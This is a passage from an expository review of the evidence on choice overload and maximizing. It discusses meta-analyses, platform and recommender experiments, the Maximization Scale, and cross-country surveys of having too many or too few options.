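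Clear preferences make larger assortments more attractive, but these figures are fairly good evidence that lacking them isn't enough to cause overload. In 58 of the 63 comparisons participants had no strong preferences or expertise, and overload still didn't reliably appear. The figures are much less informative about time pressure and complicated products, two conditions in which overload had been strongest, because the first analysis left out people who had to hurry and the second left out products with long descriptions.

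The reply also warned that choice overload could become a "moving goalpost". If its defenders add a new condition whenever an experiment fails to find it, no experiment can ever count against it. The way to avoid this is to say what the conditions are, which is what Chernev, Bockenholt and Goodman (2015), in *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload*, tried to do. Their own meta-analysis covered 99 observations and 7,202 people, and found that four conditions make overload more likely:

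- the set of options is complex, for example because no option is clearly the best;
- the task is difficult, for example because time is short;
- people are unsure what they want;
- people are mainly trying to save effort.

Chernev and his colleagues also reported that the overall effect of assortment size was significant once they accounted for moderators. This is compatible with the 2010 result because the two effects are defined differently. A plain average describes the mix of conditions that researchers happened to study, while the "overall" effect in an analysis with moderators is the predicted effect for a reference case and depends on which case is used.

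The 2010 meta-analysis predicted different effects for different kinds of study. Its reference case was an unpublished American study from 2004 in which people without clear preferences made a real choice from 30 options. The predicted *d* for that case was 0.11, too small to distinguish from zero. The prediction rises to 0.38 if the study is published in a journal, and falls to −0.39 if it stays unpublished but the participants have clear preferences. A shopkeeper can't use these numbers to predict what will happen if the shop stocks more jam, because that depends on the customers and on how the jam is displayed.

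So overload could occur predictably under the four conditions and still average out to zero across the experiments. But the four conditions may be less dependable than the 2015 analysis suggests. Publication bias can affect moderators as well as averages, since a researcher who tries several conditions may write up only the one that worked. The preregistered experiment with sixteen lengths of charity list, for instance, showed no sign that having clear preferences matters.

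### A peak that moves

If Schwartz is right that the benefits of choice rise to a peak and then fall, experiments on opposite sides of the peak should get opposite results. Each experiment compares just two assortment sizes, so it can't reveal a peak by itself. In *Reconciling the Paradoxical Findings of Choice Overload Through an Analytical Lens*, Zhang and Xu (2021) looked for evidence of one in the combined experiments.

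They distinguish two ways a moderator can change the curve. It can make the curve steeper or flatter without moving the peak. Someone who is only browsing, for example, gains less from a good option and worries less about a bad one, so the number of options matters less. A moderator can also move the peak. People who know the products can evaluate more of them before the effort becomes a burden, so their peak is further to the right.

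In the earlier example with random numbers, inspecting each option subtracted 0.01, so the net value peaked at 9 options and was lower at 24 than at 6. If an experienced shopper loses only 0.001 per option, the peak moves to 31, and going from 6 options to 24 raises the net value from 0.85 to 0.94. An experimenter who compared 6 options with 24 would therefore find overload among novices and the opposite among experts.

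Zhang and Xu worked out how the spread of results should change with assortment size under each of these possibilities. If the peak stays put and only the steepness changes, results should vary least near the peak, where the curve is almost flat, and most for the smallest and largest assortments. If the peak moves, results can vary most for mid-sized assortments, because the same size is sometimes below the peak and sometimes above it. If there is no peak, and satisfaction only rises or only falls as options increase, the spread cannot grow and then shrink under their model. They found that the spread does grow and then shrink as assortments get larger, and concluded that overload is real and that its starting point moves.

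This would explain why the 2010 meta-analysis found no link between assortment size and the amount of harm. If the peak is at 9 options for one group and 31 for another, there is no general number at which choice becomes excessive.

The argument is clever but indirect. Experimenters have mostly compared about 6 options with 24 or 30, so there are few results at either end of the range. Results in the middle may also vary more because researchers have tried more conditions there, such as time pressure and long descriptions. The charity experiment was a more direct test because it offered many different assortment sizes, and it found no peak.

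### Pension plans and supermarket shelves

Choice overload might also affect decisions that matter more than choosing a chocolate. Iyengar, Huberman and Jiang reported in 2004 that a smaller share of employees took part in American 401(k) retirement savings plans that offered more options. If the extra options caused this, the harm would be serious, because people who don't join may have much less to live on when they retire. But the finding is a correlation. Companies that offer many options may also differ in pay, staff turnover or how well they explain the plan, any of which could affect enrollment.

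Experiments on similar decisions don't back it up. In one from the 2010 meta-analysis, 191 people chose from either 6 or 63 mutual funds, and the number of funds made no difference (*d* = 0.00). In their 2011 reply, Scheibehenne and colleagues also listed a study by Bundorf and Szrek of Medicare drug plans, another of Schwartz's worries. Bundorf and Szrek were among several researchers who apparently expected overload and had trouble finding it.

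Offering fewer products does not reliably increase sales. Scheibehenne and colleagues reviewed studies of retailers that cut their assortments and found that sales sometimes rose, but in many cases fell or stayed the same. Shops with more choice also seem to have an advantage over their competitors.

This evidence counts against the idea that many customers are too overwhelmed to buy anything, but it doesn't rule out overload. A large selection attracts customers, as the table with 24 jams drew more shoppers in California. Cutting the selection could make choosing easier for customers already in the shop while sending others elsewhere, and total sales would show only the net result.

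### Restaurant listings and recommended products

In *Choice Frictions in Large Assortments*, Natan (2025) studied how customers behaved throughout their time on a food-delivery platform as its selection grew and changed. A larger selection brought in more new customers, but those who stayed ordered less often. Natan explains the drop with a model in which paying attention takes effort and people have limited information about their options. According to the model, the platform could earn more from existing customers by showing some of them fewer options.

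Data like these are hard to interpret because platforms don't add restaurants at random. Wang, Luo and Lin (2023) point out in *Estimating assortment size effects on platforms* that a meal-delivery platform may have a larger selection in areas where people benefit more from ordering. But this would usually make large selections look better than they are, so it can't easily explain why Natan's customers ordered less.

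Long, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem by running a randomized experiment with 1.6 million people on the Chinese shopping platform Alibaba, reported in *The choice overload effect in online recommender systems*. UCLA Anderson Review's *As Few as Three Options Can Be Too Many for Online Shoppers* explains that for two months in 2020, customers who asked a seller about a product but didn't buy anything within five minutes received an automatic message. The message recommended that product, either alone or followed by one, two or three similar ones.

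Customers were most likely to buy when the message contained two products, and less likely with three or four. The drop was larger for expensive items and on workdays. Overload was greatest for beauty products, electronics and food, and lower for clothing.

This is much stronger evidence for claim 1 than the jam study, because the sample is enormous and the researchers assigned the messages at random. It is also surprising, because most laboratory experiments treat six options as a small assortment, yet here three were already too many. The setting may explain this. These customers hadn't asked for recommendations, and many may have ignored a longer message without comparing the products in it. Long and colleagues attribute up to 64 percent of the drop in purchases to people who didn't click on any of the products. Customers could also still search the rest of Alibaba, just as the jam shoppers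 could still go to the shelf, so the experiment measures the effect of a longer recommendation, not a larger shop.

Sales figures also can't establish claim 2, because they don't measure satisfaction. Natan's customers may have ordered less often because scrolling through restaurants had become a chore, or because they had found better ones and needed fewer orders to be content. A person who buys nothing may be sensibly waiting, because a wide selection suggests that something better will turn up. Someone who does buy may regret it without the seller finding out.

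## Surveys of maximizers, satisficers and people with too little choice

Most of the evidence cited for claim 3, that extra options hurt maximizers more than satisficers, comes from surveys. Researchers can use surveys to ask people how they feel, which they can't learn from sales figures. Simon thought everyone satisfices, but Schwartz proposed that some people do it much more than others. To test this, he needed a way to measure the difference.

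### The Maximization Scale

*Maximizing Versus Satisficing*, published by Schwartz, Ward and colleagues in 2002, introduced a questionnaire called the Maximization Scale. The researchers began with 42 statements, 33 about maximizing and 9 about regret, and asked students to rate their agreement with each from 1 to 7. They cut the list to 22, then had 11 judges who didn't know the purpose of the research say what each statement was about. After checking which answers tended to go together, they kept 13 statements about maximizing and 5 about regret. A person's maximizing score is the average of their ratings for the 13 maximizing statements.

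Seven groups totaling 1,747 people filled in the questionnaire. Four were groups of students. The other three were 752 health workers at a seminar, 220 people at a train station and 120 people waiting at a courthouse to hear whether they would serve on a jury. Scores ranged from 1.15 to 6.62 and averaged 3.88, and no sharp line separates maximizers from satisficers.

Maximizers reported more regret, more symptoms of depression and less happiness. The table gives the pooled correlations, which can range from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no link. The last column illustrates each correlation by splitting people into higher- and lower-maximizing halves, assuming that all scores follow a bell curve.

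| | Correlation with maximizing | Share above the median, higher-maximizing half / lower-maximizing half |
|---|---|---|
| Regret | 0.52 | 67% / 33% |
| Depression | 0.34 | 61% / 39% |
| Happiness | −0.25 | 42% / 58% |

Maximizing is fairly strongly linked to regret but only modestly to happiness. Differences in maximizing account for about 6 percent of the variation in happiness (0.25 squared), and many maximizers are happier than the typical satisficer.

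The correlation between maximizing and happiness also varied a lot, from −0.10 among 401 Canadian students to −0.34 among 72 students at Swarthmore. The pooled figure may be slightly too strong, because it mixes groups such as students and middle-aged nurses, who could differ in both maximizing and happiness for unrelated reasons. The average of the samples' separate correlations, weighted by sample size, is about −0.21.

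### Regret and the direction of cause

Schwartz and his colleagues suspected that maximizers are less happy because they regret more. To test this, they predicted happiness from maximizing and regret together. The coefficient for maximizing can be calculated from three correlations: maximizing with happiness (−0.25), regret with happiness (−0.37) and maximizing with regret (0.52).

(−0.25 − 0.52 × −0.37) / (1 − 0.52²) ≈ −0.08

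Among people equally prone to regret, maximizers were barely less happy than satisficers. Controlling for regret also reduced the correlation between maximizing and depression from 0.34 to 0.19.

This is what we would expect if maximizing caused regret and regret caused unhappiness. But the formula doesn't show which came first, and the same three correlations could arise if unhappy people regretted their choices and therefore tried harder to find the best option next time. Schwartz and colleagues themselves suggested that unhappy people may blame their decisions for a disappointment that has deeper causes, and that cause and effect could run in both directions. They also advised caution about the regret analysis, because regret was so closely correlated with several measures of well-being. One of the five regret statements is about reviewing missed opportunities when thinking about how life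 is going, which is close to asking whether people are satisfied with their lives.

Some survey evidence suggests that general unhappiness doesn't fully explain why maximizers are less satisfied with what they buy. In one survey, 401 Canadian students described a recent purchase. Those who scored higher on maximizing had considered more products, taken longer to decide and felt somewhat less satisfied with what they bought (a correlation of about −0.16). Controlling for the students' general happiness only weakened this correlation to −0.13.

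### An anagram contest and a bargaining game

In one experiment, 54 students solved anagrams beside a partner who secretly worked for the researchers and solved either about twice as many as they did or half as many. After sitting beside a faster partner, maximizers lowered their rating of their own ability by 1.71 points on a seven-point scale, and satisficers lowered theirs by 0.79. The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.10), but its direction fits Schwartz's argument that maximizers depend on comparisons with other people because it is hard to know what "the best" is without looking at what others have.

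A bargaining game tested regret more directly. In each round, 84 students offered a share of a sum between $8 and $15 to a computer that imitated earlier players. If the computer accepted, the student kept the rest; if it refused, neither side got anything. In the ordinary version, students could regret an offer that was too low but never found out if they had been too generous. In the other version, the computer also revealed the smallest offer it would have accepted, which gave anyone anxious to avoid regret a new reason to offer less.

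Maximizers did offer less when they knew they would learn the minimum, keeping more than half the money in 48 percent of their offers, compared with 36 percent when they wouldn't learn it. Satisficers were unexpectedly more generous when they knew they would learn it, keeping more than half in 32 percent of their offers, compared with 39 percent when they wouldn't.

Maximizers were also less satisfied with their results, even after the researchers allowed for whether the computer had accepted. The difference appeared only when the computer accepted their offers, so success seems to have pleased them less. However, they weren't especially dissatisfied in the version meant to provoke regret. Schwartz and his colleagues suggested that their lower offers had protected them from regret. That may be right, but then the experiment provides little evidence about whether regret makes maximizers less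 satisfied.

### Better paid and less satisfied

*Looking for the "Best" Job Undermines Satisfaction* (2006) is the best-known study of maximizers making an important decision. Iyengar, Wells and Schwartz recruited 548 students at 11 American colleges and universities who were starting to look for jobs, gave them 11 statements from the Maximization Scale, and surveyed them again in February and May. They then compared the higher-scoring half of the students with the lower-scoring half.

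| | Maximizers | Satisficers |
|---|---|---|
| Starting salary | $44,515 | $37,085 |
| Satisfaction with the job accepted (1 to 9) | 7.02 | 7.58 |
| Negative feelings, November (1 to 9) | 5.54 | 4.81 |
| Negative feelings, February | 5.40 | 4.81 |
| Negative feelings, May | 4.50 | 3.91 |

Maximizers earned 20 percent more, but they felt worse throughout the search and were less satisfied with the job they took. The salary difference remained after the researchers controlled for grades, field of study and the rank of the university, and maximizers didn't get significantly more interviews or offers. They relied more on outside sources such as career offices, company rankings, family and friends, which explained part of their higher pay.

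Maximizing was not clearly a bad strategy for these graduates. The satisfaction gap was about half a point on a nine-point scale, and maximizers were still quite satisfied. The students gave their ratings before starting work, so nobody knows how they felt about the jobs themselves. The maximizers' extra $7,430 a year could easily outlast any bad feelings from that spring's job search.

It is also unclear whether maximizing caused the bad feelings. Maximizers already felt worse in November, when the search had barely begun. Iyengar and her co-authors replied that fantasizing about other jobs and wishing for more options still predicted dissatisfaction after they controlled for those early feelings. But being disappointed with a job can easily make someone wish for other options, so this doesn't settle which came first. By May, many students had also dropped out of the study or hadn't yet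 accepted a job, so the analyses of salary and job satisfaction included only a little over a hundred students.

Maximizers were more likely to say they wished they had pursued *more* options. Schwartz would say this is because maximizers can't stop thinking about what might have been. It could equally mean that they had too few good jobs to choose from.

### Wanting the best, or having trouble deciding?

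The meaning of the correlation with unhappiness depends on the questionnaire, whose 13 statements cover quite different things. "I never settle for second best" is plainly about wanting the best. "Renting videos is really difficult" is about trouble deciding, which someone can have without caring much about finding the best film. Others are about struggling to write a letter, liking lists that rank things, or fantasizing about a different life.

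Trouble making decisions is a common symptom of depression, and people who fantasize about a different life may well dislike the one they have. A questionnaire that counts these as signs of maximizing will make maximizers look unhappy even if wanting the best does no harm.

Diab, Gillespie and Highhouse (2008), in *Are maximizers really unhappy?*, tested this with a new nine-statement scale. They kept three of the original statements and added others more closely focused on finding the best option, such as "I will wait for the best option, no matter how long it takes." They gave both scales to students and had complete data from 191.

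| Correlation with | Original scale | New scale |
|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction | −0.24 | 0.04 |
| Neuroticism | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| Indecisiveness | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Regret | 0.45 | 0.27 |

The link with dissatisfaction disappeared, although maximizers were still more prone to regret. The new scale also better predicted how people said they would behave in dilemmas such as whether to buy a good car in the wrong color or keep looking. With 191 students, the true correlation with life satisfaction could be from about −0.10 to 0.18, so a weak link with unhappiness remains possible. The results suggest that much of the original link came from statements that were not about wanting the best.

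The new scale also has a problem, because a satisficer with a very high threshold might agree with "I have the highest standards for myself."

Schwartz largely accepted the criticism. In *On the meaning and measurement of maximization*, Cheek and Schwartz (2016) reviewed 11 competing scales and proposed that maximizing consists of the goal of getting the best and the strategy of searching through the alternatives. They argued that regret and trouble deciding may cause or result from maximizing but aren't part of it. In *What does it mean to maximize?*, Cheek and Goebel (2020) likewise argued that measures of maximizing shouldn't include trouble deciding.

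Wanting the best looks harmless when researchers separate it from the other two parts of the original maximization scale. The clearest figures come from *Choosing to be happy?* (Bruine de Bruin, Parker and Strough, 2016), which used a national panel of 2,221 American adults. Participants completed the scale in 2010 and reported in a 2012 survey how they had felt the day before. The correlations for each part control for the other two.

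| | Positive feelings | Negative feelings |
|---|---|---|
| Whole scale | −0.14 | 0.20 |
| Searching for alternatives | −0.08 | 0.13 |
| Trouble deciding | −0.13 | 0.14 |
| High standards | 0.06 | −0.03 |

Searching is weakly linked to feeling worse. The two-year gap makes it less likely that a passing bad mood produced both sets of answers, but the researchers didn't have the same measure of feelings from 2010, so lasting unhappiness could still explain the result. The link with searching is also less consistent than the link with trouble deciding. Turner, Rim and colleagues (2012) measured the two separately in *The Maximization Inventory* and found that searching was unrelated to happiness.

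Cheek and Schwartz describe a series of experiments in which Ma and Roese put people into a maximizing frame of mind, defined as comparing options and aiming for the best. These people felt more regret and dissatisfaction and were more likely to return or switch products. This is better evidence than a correlation that maximizing can make people less satisfied with a purchase, though a temporary frame of mind is not the same as a lifelong habit. Shiner found that maximizers were less satisfied than satisficers after irreversible decisions but more satisfied after reversible ones, at least in the short term. If this finding is right, Schwartz's advice to make decisions irreversible may suit maximizers least.

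### Do larger assortments hurt maximizers more?

Even a perfect measure of maximizing would leave claim 3 open, because none of the surveys and experiments above compared maximizers' reactions to small and large assortments. The claim is easier to see in an equation:

satisfaction = *a* + *b* × maximizing + *c* × options + *d* × maximizing × options

If *b* is negative, maximizers are less satisfied on average than satisficers, which could be true however many options they have. Claim 3 requires *d* to be negative, meaning that each added option lowers a maximizer's satisfaction more than a satisficer's, or raises it less.

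Most tests have not found that maximizing makes choice overload more likely. In their 2010 meta-analysis, Scheibehenne and colleagues listed four studies that tested this, including their own with classical CDs, and none established the effect. They added that a more reliable measure of maximizing, designed for the type of product being chosen, might change the result. Small experiments also often miss a difference between two effects, so these null results are weaker evidence against the claim than they may seem.

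Moser, Phelan and colleagues reported a larger test in 2017 in *No Such Thing as Too Much Chocolate*. They built an online chocolate shop and randomly gave each of 611 people 12, 24, 40, 50, 60 or 72 bars to choose from. One in ten would receive the bar they picked. Participants filled in the original Maximization Scale beforehand and rated their satisfaction with their choice from 1 to 7 after checking out.

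Maximizers were less satisfied, as in earlier research. Someone one standard deviation above the average maximizing score was about 0.2 points less satisfied than someone one standard deviation below it. Going from a shop with 12 bars to one with 72 lowered the estimated rating by only 0.05 points, and the drop was only about 0.04 points larger for the higher-scoring person than for the lower-scoring one.

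That last estimate is less precise than the other two. Within the range that Moser and colleagues considered plausible for *d*, the maximizer's rating could fall by anywhere from about 0.4 points more than the satisficer's to 0.3 points less. A difference of 0.4 would matter, because ratings had a standard deviation of only about 1. The researchers also left out ten people who had rushed through the survey giving identical answers and would have had a disproportionate effect on the results. This seems sensible, but it is a little worrying that ten people out of 621 could affect the results so much.

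The smallest shop had 12 bars, so the experiment would have missed any harm that begins between 6 and 12 options. Everyone had to pick something, and nobody had yet tasted the chocolate when they rated it. Scrolling through 72 pictures of chocolate bars is also much easier than comparing 72 apartments.

One earlier experiment pointed the other way. Moser and her colleagues report that maximizers in it put a higher dollar value on a soda they had chosen from 6 than on one chosen from 24. Maximizers may also harm themselves by seeking out large assortments. Dar-Nimrod and others found that they gave up more time or effort to get more options and were then less satisfied with what they chose. That could make maximizers worse off even if *d* were zero, but only if larger assortments make people less satisfied, and the pooled experiments gave no general support for that.

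### Too few options in six countries

Elena Reutskaja and her colleagues, including Schwartz and Iyengar, asked people how many options they had and how many they wanted, whereas in most research on choice overload the researcher decides what counts as a large assortment. They surveyed about 7,400 people in Brazil, China, India, Japan, Russia and the United States about their choices of soft drinks, cars, homes, doctors, jobs and education. The researchers counted people with more options than their ideal number as overloaded, and people with fewer as experiencing choice deprivation.

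*Is Having Too Many Choices (Versus Too Few) Really the Greater Problem*, the researchers' own account in Behavioral Scientist, says that people reported too few options 51 percent of the time, too many 14 percent of the time, and the number they wanted 35 percent of the time. Overload was rarest in India (5 percent) and Russia (6 percent). Americans reported it more often, but in large numbers only for homes and soft drinks.

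Having too few options was also more strongly linked to dissatisfaction than having too many in most cases. People with too few were less satisfied with their choices in all six countries, whereas having too many made no difference to satisfaction in some kinds of choice in Japan and China. The difference was largest for American patients, for whom having too few doctors to choose from could lower satisfaction six times as much as having too many. Having far too many options was not consistently worse than having slightly too many, which doesn't fit well with the idea that the harm keeps growing as options increase.

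These results don't contradict Schwartz's basic thesis, but they suggest that most people, in most of the decisions the survey covered, haven't reached the point where extra options become harmful. At least outside the United States, this is a serious problem for his book's broader picture of overload as a normal part of modern life. The survey didn't measure overall happiness, so it doesn't test claim 4.

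Self-reports can't establish whether too little choice causes dissatisfaction. A patient who dislikes her doctor may conclude that she had too few to choose from, so dissatisfaction could be a cause of the reported lack of choice as well as a result of it. She may also want one good doctor nearby rather than a longer list, in which case adding more bad doctors wouldn't help. Behavioral Scientist acknowledges that testing cause and effect requires experiments in which researchers assign the sets of options.

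The survey also measures people's choice against the number of options they consider ideal, but Schwartz argues in part that people want more choice than is good for them. Someone who wants more options could be wrong about the benefits, like the students who were free to swap their photographs or posters. This possibility is a reason to doubt people's stated ideals, but it isn't evidence that having more doctors or jobs to choose from would make them less satisfied.
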